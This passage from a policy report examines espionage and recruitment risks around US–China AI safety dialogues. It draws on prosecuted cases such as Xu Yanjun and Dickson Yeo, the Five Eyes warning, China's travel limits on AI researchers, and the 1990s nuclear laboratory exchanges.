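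American officials today are fairly open about wanting such information. Chow reported that when Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, defended official AI talks in July 2026, she mentioned both understanding China's vulnerabilities and learning "how to exploit" them. A Chinese counterintelligence officer would have little reason to assume that Americans in unofficial talks were less interested.

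American analysts also collected information on CICIR. For the Open Source Center's profile, they used the institute's website to record which foreigners its researchers had met, when, and on what subject, which gave a fair guide to the institute's interests. Participants also publish some of what they learn. Segal's 2017 account, for example, showed that the Chinese side would not discuss military cyber operations and was still angry that the United States had indicted five Chinese military hackers.

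Americans probably learn less from such conversations than they reveal. Chinese participants can rely on official documents, and they have more to fear from saying too much, particularly since Beijing widened its legal definition of espionage in 2023. But because Beijing publishes less, even a small remark from a Chinese participant may tell a foreign listener something new.

### Whether to exclude them

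The case for exclusion is strongest where contact gives an intelligence service practical help. Thorne advises universities and companies to consider restricting dealings with BIETA, because joint research could strengthen the MSS and the Chinese military. The same reasoning applies to a technical AI session with company engineers. CICIR's researchers study foreign policy, so they would add little to a discussion of how to test a model, but their employer could benefit from what they learned there. A university department could usually supply a better-qualified participant.

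Excluding CICIR from political discussions is harder to justify. Its researchers write for influential readers, and CSIS says the institute has significant influence on how Chinese leaders think about foreign policy. At the November 2017 round, the American side warned that China seemed to be backsliding on its 2015 promise not to hack foreign companies for commercial gain. Greitens notes that US agencies have since blamed hackers linked to the MSS for many operations. CICIR is part of that ministry, so it was a sensible place to deliver the warning, provided someone passed it on.

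There is little public evidence that anybody did, and Segal heard no Chinese response to the warning. An intelligence institute may also change a message on its way up, for instance by presenting an offer of restraint as a sign of weakness. The two governments now have other means of reaching each other. By November 2026 they were moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). CICIR is most useful as a messenger when official contact has broken down, as it did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

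China specialists know that CICIR belongs to the MSS, and CSIS, which spent years in dialogue with the institute, tells readers of its translations so. A 28-year-old machine-learning researcher on a first trip to Beijing is much less likely to know, and CICIR's own website did not mention the ministry when the Open Source Center studied it. Defenders of contact also argue that everybody knows who CICIR is, but this argument works only if organisers tell each participant plainly, before the meeting, which of the other guests work for an intelligence ministry.

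A ban would also cover only the institutes whose intelligence ties are known. The MSS could send its questions through a university professor or a less familiar institute, and the Americans would lose the one advantage of dealing with CICIR, which is knowing whom they are talking to. CISS, at Tsinghua University, does research for Chinese ministries and has kept some members of its AI team anonymous. An organiser worried about intelligence collection might learn more by asking for those names than by excluding CICIR's institute director.

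## Scholars recruited as agents through invitations and paid reports

A researcher from CICIR, or from another institute run by an intelligence service, may want only conversation from a foreign guest. Other Chinese intelligence officers have tried to turn guests into paid sources through lectures, academic visits and commissioned papers. Four prosecutions show how they targeted an aviation engineer, a doctoral student, a marine scientist and the head of a think tank. Each case involved a trip to China.

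The public evidence is uneven. A jury heard the case against the MSS officer Xu Yanjun, and the student, Dickson Yeo, signed an agreed statement of facts. An Estonian court handled the case of the marine scientist, Tarmo Kõuts, in closed session. Most public information about the German political scientist, Klaus L., comes from the prosecutors who charged him.

### Xu Yanjun's lecture invitation

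Xu became an intelligence officer in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in the MSS. From at least December 2013, he sought the trade secrets of leading aviation companies. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how he used aliases, front companies and universities to get company employees to China, often by inviting them to give a university presentation, and paid them a stipend on top of their travel costs.

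In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati received an invitation of this kind. Two months later he or she spoke at a Chinese university and met Xu there. Xu wanted to know about the company's composite engine fan module, which no other firm had been able to copy. After the trip the FBI took over the engineer's side of the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. GE Aviation was cooperating with the FBI, and Xu received a two-page company document labeled with a warning against disclosure.

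A month later Xu asked for the file directory of the engineer's work computer. A directory contains only the names of files, but he would have learned from it what else to ask for. On 1 April he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, carrying cash and photographs of his target, and police arrested him.

A federal jury convicted Xu on 5 November 2021 of attempted economic espionage, attempted theft of trade secrets and two related conspiracies. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison on 16 November 2022, according to Fox Business' *Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for espionage targeting GE Aviation* (2022). The United States released him in a prisoner exchange with China two years later. Prosecutors did not charge the engineer, according to FLYING's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage*.

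The US Department of Justice found that Xu and his colleagues hacked or copied guests' computers in hotel rooms while other MSS staff took the guests out to dinner. A dialogue participant who left a laptop in a hotel room during a banquet could lose files the same way, even without saying anything indiscreet.

Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, helped Xu identify people the MSS might recruit. Xu had registered him as an overseas agent in January 2014, and Ji supplied background reports on at least nine people in America. A jury convicted Ji in September 2022. An intelligence service may therefore already have a file on someone who receives a flattering invitation.

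### Dickson Yeo's talk in Beijing

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student in public policy, gave a talk in Beijing in 2015 on politics in Southeast Asia. Afterwards, several people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo accepted as accurate, he came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. He refused but kept working for the operatives.

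The operatives wanted Yeo to give them non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", at first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. At one meeting in a hotel room in China, an operative asked him for such information about the US Department of Commerce, artificial intelligence and the trade war. The statement doesn't record whether Yeo learned anything about AI.

More than once, all his contacts gave him exactly the same assignment, so he concluded that one central authority in Beijing was sending out the questions. That fits Mattis's view that Chinese collectors arrive with specific questions.

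Yeo then used much the same approach on Americans. In 2018, on instructions, he set up a fake consulting company under the name of a well-known American firm and advertised jobs. He later told investigators that he received more than 400 résumés, 90 per cent of them from US military or government personnel with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site for people with useful jobs, and the site's software kept suggesting more. His contacts advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

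Three Americans wrote reports for him:

- A civilian on the Air Force's F-35B programme, who had money troubles, also told him what Japan's purchase of F-35 aircraft could mean for international politics.
- An army officer at the Pentagon, who had confided in Yeo about the trauma of serving in Afghanistan, wrote about how an American withdrawal from that country would affect China. Yeo paid at least $2,000 into the bank account of the officer's wife.
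- A State Department employee who was worried about retirement received $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving member of the cabinet.

Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. In November 2019 he flew to the United States, intending to tell the army officer whom he really worked for and to ask for classified information, but officials stopped him at the airport before he could ask. He pleaded guilty on 24 July 2020 to acting as an agent of a foreign power without notifying the Attorney General, and a judge later sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. The statement does not say that he obtained any classified information.

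### Tarmo Kõuts and Klaus L.

Kõuts worked at Tallinn University of Technology and had sat since 2006 on the scientific committee of a NATO undersea research centre in Italy, the South China Morning Post reported. The centre's studies help NATO's warships and submarines. According to The Daily Beast's *Top NATO Scientist With Security Clearance Busted Spying for China*, Chinese military intelligence recruited him during a visit to China. Gript reported that he began working for it in 2018 with an accomplice. ERR News' *Paper* quoted an Estonian newspaper as reporting that he had seen nothing wrong with the first proposal.

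The authorities detained Kõuts in September 2020. On 2 March 2021, after a plea deal, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, which made him the first Estonian citizen convicted of spying for China, according to ERR News' *AK*. ERR News' *Court sentences Estonian marine scientist to prison for spying for China* reports that the court also confiscated about €17,000 that he had earned from the crime. That averages well under €1,000 a month from 2018 to his arrest. Aleksander Toots, the deputy head of Estonian counter-intelligence, mentioned money as one of Kõuts's motives. Toots also said that Kõuts had never handed over sensitive military data, The Nomad Today reported. Because the hearing was closed, outsiders cannot judge how valuable the information he did hand over was.

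Klaus L. had run a think tank since 2001 and knew many senior politicians. According to prosecutors cited in Hong Kong Free Press' *German academic charged with spying for China* (2021), Chinese intelligence officers approached him in June 2010 while he was on a lecture trip to Shanghai. The prosecutors said he regularly passed on information, mostly from his political contacts, before or after state visits and multinational conferences, and that the service paid him a fee and covered his travel. DW's *Germany charges man with spying for China* (2021) adds that he had been lecturing at Tongji University and that the arrangement lasted until the authorities stopped a trip to Macau in November 2019.

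Prosecutors charged Klaus L. in May 2021, and police arrested him that July. Prosecutors later charged his wife with helping him, according to the South China Morning Post. The journalist Finbarr Bermingham described German reports that Klaus L. had also been a source for Germany's foreign intelligence service for about fifty years.

In *Chinesische Spionagetätigkeiten*, a question to the Bavarian government, the state legislator Schulze (2023) wrote that a Munich court gave a former employee of the Hanns Seidel Foundation a two-year suspended sentence in December 2021 for spying for China. The government neither confirmed nor disputed this in its answer. The description matches Klaus L., who had worked for the foundation.

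### From a harmless report to non-public information

The cases follow a similar sequence, although some skip a step. It starts with an invitation that flatters the target. Universities routinely invite foreign experts to lecture and often pay for the flight, so a guest has little reason to wonder who is behind the offer.

The recruiter then offers the target a small paid assignment on a familiar subject. A doctoral student can write about politics in Southeast Asia mostly from public sources, and the report may tell an intelligence service very little. But the service learns how well the person writes, whom they know, and that they will take money from a client they haven't checked. The target also gets used to the payments.

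The client then asks for information that isn't public. "Scuttlebutt" was a good word for this because it suggests office gossip, which people don't expect to be jailed for sharing. Yeo would have asked the army officer for classified information only after that.

Refusing gets harder as the recruitment goes on. The State Department employee feared that his superiors would find out about the report and that he would lose his pension, even though Yeo had not told him it was going to the Chinese government. Someone in that position can't easily tell a security office about the approach without also admitting what they have already done. An intelligence officer wouldn't need to threaten the target, who could work this out alone.

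The pace varied widely. Xu asked for design information ten months after the first invitation, without first commissioning a harmless report. That may have made his purpose more obvious, though the FBI was answering his messages by then. Klaus L. allegedly supplied information for nine years.

The early work can also carry legal risk. MyNorthwest's *Russian convicted of spying in Germany, gets suspended term* describes a research assistant at the University of Augsburg who met a Russian vice consul in 2019. The diplomat said at first that he worked for a bank whose clients wanted to invest in aerospace. The assistant gave him material compiled entirely from public sources, including some on the Ariane space launcher. The court convicted the assistant, concluding that he had begun to suspect the truth in February 2021 but had still delivered more material that April. Russian military intelligence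 has also used academics in Estonia. In June 2024 a court there sentenced Viatcheslav Morozov, a political scientist, to six years and three months, according to the Estonian Internal Security Service's *The court convicted Viatcheslav Morozov of intelligence activity* (2024).

A paid lecture may sometimes be all an intelligence service needs from a scholar. On 20 May 2026 German police arrested a married couple in Munich on suspicion of working for a Chinese intelligence service. According to *German authorities arrest 2 on China espionage allegations* (Hallam, 2026), prosecutors believe the couple cultivated professors of aerospace, computer science and AI, posing at times as translators or as employees of a car parts supplier. Some scientists then travelled to China to give paid lectures to what they thought was a civilian audience, but prosecutors allege that the listeners worked for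 state arms companies.

If that is true, the professors, without becoming agents, gave foreign weapons engineers a chance to question them. Investigators also took steps involving ten people who were not suspects, Euronews (2026) reported. The federal investigation was still open in July, according to the Bavarian government's answer to Rinderspacher (2026) in *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 07.07.2026*. No court has tested the allegations. Of these cases, this one is closest to the situation of people who attend AI dialogues.

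### The Five Eyes bulletin and China's denial

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about recruitment on job sites. The agencies called it unprecedented, according to Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn China Spying Threat Prompts Warning From US, Allies* (2026). The bulletin, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, concerns China's military intelligence services and does not mention the MSS. It lists academics and think-tank employees among the targets because they may have indirect access to government information.

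The agencies describe a process much like the one Yeo used. Recruiters pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or personnel firms outside China and advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts. They rank résumés by the applicants' likely access to sensitive information and may interview promising candidates by video. Candidates then write a trial report, for instance on China's relations with another country. If the client likes it, the recruiter explains that further reports will need more privileged information and moves the conversation to an encrypted app. The writer receives a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of somebody they have never met.

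A trial report based on public information is a concern mainly because recruiters can use it to choose whom to approach with the next request. In a case study in the NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, candidates had often shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves before they realised that something was wrong. The agencies give a different reason for concern, which is that even unclassified details about policy or military strategy can be combined with more sensitive reporting to build a fuller picture. This is plausible but less persuasive, because it could apply to nearly anything a policy expert writes, including work published for free.

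The bulletin gives no figures for how many people the recruiters approached or how many agreed, although the agencies mention prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn security clearances. It mainly covers government and military secrets and does not mention AI. None of the sample topics for trial reports is technical.

China rejected the warning the next day. Its embassy in London called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander" and accused Britain of acting like a thief who shouts "catch thief", according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency* (2026). In Beijing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said it was ironic for the world's largest intelligence alliance to accuse China of spying, according to Xinhua's *Five Eyes Alliance" claiming China "spy threat" in itself ironic* (2026).

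The Five Eyes countries do spy on China, but that doesn't show the bulletin is false. The claim of fabrication is hard to reconcile with Yeo's guilty plea, in which he admitted to using a fake consultancy and paying people for reports that he sent to Chinese intelligence. His case doesn't show how common the method is now, and neither government has published evidence that does.

### Whether a dialogue is a likely place to start

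None of the four cases is known to have begun at a meeting between delegations with a public agenda. Xu's target and Klaus L. were in China to give lectures, and Kõuts was on a visit. Yeo's talk comes closest to such a meeting, but the agreed statement does not name the event or its organiser.

An intelligence officer has practical reasons to prefer a guest who comes alone. The host controls the schedule and can introduce the guest to anyone, and paying a fee does not arouse suspicion. Participants in a dialogue travel with colleagues, who may notice if one of them keeps leaving for private dinners. Some of those colleagues are former officials who can recognize a recruitment attempt.

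Court records could still omit a dialogue's role in a recruitment. Suppose a Chinese participant meets a scientist at a dialogue in Geneva and passes the scientist's name to the MSS, and eight months later a university in Nanjing sends the scientist an invitation. Investigators would start with the invitation because it left emails and a plane ticket, and the earlier conversation might never come up, even at a trial.

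Two of the cases also show how recruited agents can use meetings. Klaus L. allegedly reported on multinational conferences, and Yeo went to events at Washington think tanks in 2019 to look for people who might write papers. Organisers who worry only about the Chinese delegation could overlook an agent who is a German or Singaporean guest, or a member of their own delegation.

A more recent case involves private visits instead of conferences. On 1 December 2026 a grand jury charged Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Jin repeatedly came to the United States to collect information from current and former officials for the MSS, under cover of working for a Beijing think tank. In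 September, border officers questioned Jin on the way to see a friend in Washington. The friend may be a retired official and had not expected the visit. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US* reports that Jin told the FBI that Chinese officials had invented the think-tank story and had helped with business matters in return for information. No court has convicted Jin, whose trial is due in early 2027.

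Intelligence officers have much less need of meetings to find policy experts now that they can recruit online. Yeo's single fake company drew about ten times as many applicants as there were attendees at the Brookings–Tsinghua round in Munich in 2026, and most of the applicants said what access they had. An officer who recruits online can also stay in China, whereas Xu was arrested because he went to Belgium.

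Personal contact still helps a recruiter who wants something more serious. Yeo met the army officer several times and won his trust before planning to ask for secrets. *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Government of Canada's edition of the bulletin, warns that a recruiter may invite a target to another country to meet "clients" who are really intelligence officers.

Online job advertisements are probably a poor way to reach leading AI researchers. An engineer at a frontier company is unlikely to apply for part-time work as a geopolitical analyst, and a few thousand dollars would mean little to someone on that salary. An invitation to address an admiring audience might work better. Dialogues therefore matter more for recruiting AI specialists than for recruiting the officials Yeo targeted, because an invitation can seem natural when it comes after a meeting at a dialogue.

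### What convictions cannot show

All these prosecutions concern operations that failed. Recruits who were never caught don't appear in court records, and a more careful officer than Xu wouldn't have carried photographs of his target to Belgium. Prosecutors also need evidence they can use in court, so they are more likely to bring cases that involve payments and written messages. A scientist who shared an unpublished idea over dinner without being paid would leave neither. The absence of dialogues from these four cases is therefore only weak evidence that dialogues are safe.

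The cases can also make ordinary academic life look more suspicious than it is. Thousands of people innocently do nearly everything the scholars did at first, such as lecturing abroad or writing a paper for a fee. Even if every recruited scholar had accepted a paid invitation, it would not follow that many people who accept one become spies. The same goes for taking a job through a Chinese talent programme, since most of that recruitment is open hiring.

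Ancestry is no better as a warning sign. Kõuts is Estonian and Klaus L. is German. After Yeo's guilty plea, the former Singaporean official Bilahari Kausikan said that "one fool like this can get all Singaporeans suspected" (Sim, *Singapore reputation concerns after Jun Wei Yeo admits being Chinese spy*). Siow and Sim, in *Singapore spy case*, found that many people in Southeast Asia see pride in their Chinese roots as separate from loyalty to Beijing. If an intelligence service targets people of Chinese descent, that is no reason to treat them as suspects.

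Official suspicion can also prove unfounded. In 2025 prosecutors in Munich investigated a Chinese-born student at the Technical University of Munich over suspected breaches of secrecy in a department that works on batteries. They dropped the case that July for lack of evidence, according to the Bavarian government's answer to Rinderspacher (2025). By then the press had reported the investigation.

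## China's travel limits on AI researchers and the contest for talent

Chinese officials also fear losing secrets or people when researchers travel abroad. In early 2025 they were advising leading AI researchers and company founders not to visit the United States, and they have since begun requiring some of them to get approval for any foreign trip. A dialogue organiser who invites an engineer from a Chinese AI company may now need the consent of a government office that does not explain its decisions.

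### From advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal reported the first warnings on 28 February 2025. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), the authorities worried that experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that another country might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* traced the second worry to Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request. It added that people who travelled anyway had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned. GZERO Media (2025) noted that officials in China's technology hubs had issued warnings but that there was no formal ban.

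DeepSeek's staff faced tighter limits. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff to stop them leaving China without approval, NDTV reported, citing the technology news site The Information. NDTV described stricter government rules, but The Decoder wrote that nobody had confirmed whether the state or DeepSeek's own managers had given the order, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees it covered. The managers had their own reason to restrict travel, since an engineer who left for a competitor would take unpublished methods along.

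By May 2026 the government was clearly involved. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Some of them had previously only had to report their trips. Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but applying such rules to private firms was new. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer, so a young engineer could need permission when the chief executive does not.

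The limits grew again in September. According to a further Bloomberg report, summarised for Taiwanese readers in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips, and Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time. This was not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every listed person's family. An engineer's husband or daughter is unlikely to know how to train a model, so the extension does little to stop leaks. It makes more sense as a way to stop emigration, because people whose families stay behind have a strong reason to come home.

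Anonymous sources supplied nearly all of this, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry answered Bloomberg's questions. But the accounts, which come from several news organisations over nineteen months, are broadly consistent, and the government has published rules with a similar purpose.

### The law behind the limits

A new regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on such a ban. Someone who commits an offence abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three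 years after returning.

The announcement alarmed many Chinese people. A Beijing resident told the Globe and Mail, in an article republished as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), that there had been no panic "until my social media was full of posts warning about Sept. 15". China's internet regulator replied that the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026).

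The regulation does not explain the approval list. *841 号令深度解读*, by the lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026), points out that the regulation creates no general requirement to get permission before leaving the country. Article 4 applies only to people who have broken a rule, and a researcher on the list need not have broken any. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, may be a better legal basis. Its Article 33 lets the state security authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they think that person might endanger national security once abroad.

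The same revision widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to cover other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. A Chinese engineer at a dialogue cannot be sure that it is legal to mention how many chips a company has or which foreign supplier it depends on.

The MSS has used stories to warn the public of the danger. In August 2023, soon after joining the social media service WeChat, it described two Chinese citizens whom it accused of spying for the CIA. One, surnamed Zeng, worked for a defence company that had sent him to study in Italy. An American diplomat there befriended him over dinners, outings and trips to the opera, then asked for military information. The other, surnamed Hao, was a student in Japan who met an American embassy official while applying for a visa. The official offered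 meals and gifts, asked for help with a paper, and then introduced Hao to a colleague, who recruited Hao. Outsiders can't check either story, but both resemble the sequence Western prosecutors describe in the cases of Dickson Yeo and Klaus L.

The case of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, most clearly shows Beijing's worry about losing people and technology together. Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026. It had already barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg cited. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese association that advises exporters, argued that Article 4 now gives such bans a clear legal basis. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits on AI staff were not necessarily a response to Manus, though preventing technology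 leaks remained an important goal of the policy.

### Talent programmes, hidden contracts and ordinary jobs

Western governments also fear that China will hire away the people who know how to build advanced technology. Much of their concern goes back to the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Communist Party's personnel department started in 2008 to attract scientists from abroad. Chinese universities and companies proposed candidates, and successful candidates received a salary, a bonus, research money and help with housing. Many moved to China full time, while others kept their jobs abroad and worked in China for part of the year.

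The Thousand Talents Plan's part-time appointments caused most of the trouble, because a scientist could work for two institutions while only one of them knew. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017 and that some contracts forbade recruits to disclose the terms. By then Beijing had stopped publicising the plan. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was recruiting in sensitive fields such as semiconductors.

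Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, held American government grants while he had a Thousand Talents contract with a university in Wuhan that promised up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying to federal investigators about the plan and of tax offences, but prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. In 2025, after completing his sentence, he openly took a full-time post in Shenzhen, which was an ordinary, legal job change. Both arrangements differ from what the MSS officer Xu Yanjun wanted, which was for the engineer at GE Aviation to stay in the job and send documents.

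Congress tried to separate these cases in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. For a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", the law requires both a suspect bargain and a suspect sponsor. The bargain exists when someone receives a benefit, such as pay, research funds, a title or free travel, in exchange for accepting at least one of nine conditions. These include:

- transferring an American institution's non-public information without authorisation
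- recruiting other researchers into the programme
- hiding the arrangement from an employer or a federal funding agency
- signing a contract that the researcher can leave only in extraordinary circumstances

The sponsor must be in a country of concern (China, Iran, North Korea or Russia) or appear on a Pentagon list. Scientists who apply for federal research money must certify that they do not belong to such a programme.

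A free flight to a dialogue in Beijing does not meet this definition unless the traveller promises something on the list in return. The act also protects conferences and other open scientific exchanges, except where a listed institution or programme runs or pays for them, so an organiser should check whether the host is listed. But the certification does not apply to the people whose knowledge matters most, because an engineer at a frontier company who has no federal grant does not have to sign it.

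Open hiring can move as much knowledge as theft does, and more of it is useful, because a new employee can answer questions, notice mistakes and remember which experiments failed. Trade secrets law generally lets people take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's confidential information. In AI, the two are hard to separate when an algorithmic insight is short enough to remember. Recruitment and theft can also involve the same person. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, and an American jury later convicted him of stealing AI trade secrets.

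### Where the researchers are

Beijing has good reason to worry about losing AI researchers. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
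| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2019, about 38 top AI researchers worked in China for every 100 who had earned their first degree there. The figure rose to about 60 in 2022. China was still educating many more top researchers than it employed, and the United States depended on this surplus. By 2022, slightly more of the top researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China than from the United States.

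Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI scientists who were at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still were. Better jobs at home may help China more in the contest for talent than return programmes do. A 2025 study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

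These figures count only people who publish, so they leave out company engineers whose best work stays secret, the kind of people both governments most want to keep. The conference data also end before DeepSeek became famous and before the travel limits began.

The limits may drive some people away. Bloomberg noted that engineers with international ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Someone who expects to become important enough for the list has a reason to leave before being added to it.

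No public case links an AI safety dialogue to a job offer or a place in a talent programme. Some prominent participants have changed countries or employers, but they did so well before these dialogues existed. Andrew Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, and Ya-Qin Zhang went from Microsoft to Baidu in 2014. An offer that began at a dialogue would be hard to trace, but recruiters have little need of dialogues to find candidates. The author list of a single large AI conference gives them thousands of names, with employers and specialities, while a dialogue has perhaps forty participants, many of them older than the people usually hired to train models.

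### Who can still come to a dialogue

The meetings have continued since the first warnings in 2025. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have met in Dubai and Munich, the Carnegie Endowment has hosted Chinese participants in Singapore, and IDAIS has met in Shanghai. The reported limits concern people at AI companies, whereas most Chinese participants in such dialogues are university scholars, think-tank researchers and retired officers. Retired officers may need permission to travel under older, separate rules.

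According to the Wall Street Journal, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another Chinese start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. If someone like Liang declines a summit that heads of government attend, a private workshop is unlikely to attract him. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singaporean research school RSIS, who expected elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders while students and mid-career engineers became less mobile. Bloomberg's reporting suggests nearly the opposite for China's AI companies, since their most valuable people are the ones who need approval to travel.

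When Chinese officials were only discouraging visits to the United States, researchers could avoid the problem by meeting in a third country, in a city such as Singapore or Dubai. An approval requirement for all foreign travel covers third countries too, so the remaining choices are to meet in China or online.

Meeting in China allows the Chinese engineers to attend but may deter the Americans. Some will remember Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who talked to Chinese officials and experts for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit organisation. Chinese authorities detained him days after Meng's arrest and accused him of spying. They released him almost three years later, when Meng was allowed to fly home. The 2026 regulation adds smaller risks. Under Article 3, whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials check it, so a vague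 description of a sensitive workshop could cause trouble for the host. Article 5 allows a ban of one to five years on foreigners who give false information when applying for a visa.

Video calls require no border crossing and remove the risk of a hotel room search. But any participant can record the call or have a colleague listen off-screen, so a cautious engineer might reasonably say less than in person. Calls also lack the shared meals and corridor conversations of an in-person meeting.

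Organisers also risk late cancellations. Under Article 6 of the regulation, officials need not tell people they are barred from leaving the country if telling them could affect national security. A scientist could accept an invitation, prepare a paper and learn of the ban only at the airport. The foreign host would then have to guess whether the scientist was ill, had lost interest or was in trouble, and pressing for an answer could make any trouble worse.

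The need for approval probably changes who comes and how they talk, though nobody has published evidence that measures this. An official who has to answer for any leak will find it easier to approve a policy scholar than the engineer who trained the newest model. An engineer who does get permission is likely to speak carefully, because a mistake could lead officials to refuse the next trip and perhaps family holidays too. Samm Sacks nonetheless found people candid in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, after the approval rule had become public, but nobody on the Chinese side needed permission to travel to those meetings because they were held in China.

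China's travel limits make Americans less likely to meet a Chinese engineer with valuable knowledge, so they have less to gain from careless talk on the Chinese side. The limits also increase the risk that what the Americans say will be reported. Chinese participants who do attend may have to give the authorities a detailed account of every contact, even if no intelligence service was interested in the meeting beforehand.

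## The US–China nuclear laboratory exchanges and the Peter Lee case

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists visited one another's laboratories to discuss how to guard nuclear material and check compliance with arms treaties. They knew far more secrets than most people who attend AI dialogues, so their exchanges are the closest historical parallel. The programme stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Nobody has shown publicly that a secret leaked through the programme, but the physicist Peter Lee gave classified research to Chinese weapons scientists on a trip of his own.

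### How the laboratories came to meet

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) traces the contacts largely to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who visited Los Alamos in 1978. Few people knew then that Yang had close ties to China's weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to tour the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, but Agnew said he told them very little. He brought back rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse and a Chinese request for Permissive Action Links, the nuclear weapon locks that the United States had described to the Soviet Union twenty years earlier. The Department of Energy, which owns the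 laboratories, refused it.

Both sides used these visits to gather information. Three of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in 1990 worked with American intelligence analysts. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists and still gave the group extraordinary access.

The formal programme began in 1994. The US government wanted China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, guard its nuclear material better and stop any nuclear transfers to Pakistan. The State Department therefore asked the Department of Energy to set up exchanges between its three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) described the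 exchanges as unofficial because scientists held the discussions while officials on each side supervised. They resembled a Track II dialogue in that respect, but the two governments paid for them and approved the topics.

The largest joint project, a demonstration near Beijing in July 1998, showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to protect and keep track of nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese supplied the material and the instruments that measured it, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The scientists also held workshops on export controls, atmospheric modelling and treaty monitoring, and worked on a glossary, as the Brookings–Tsinghua teams did decades later.

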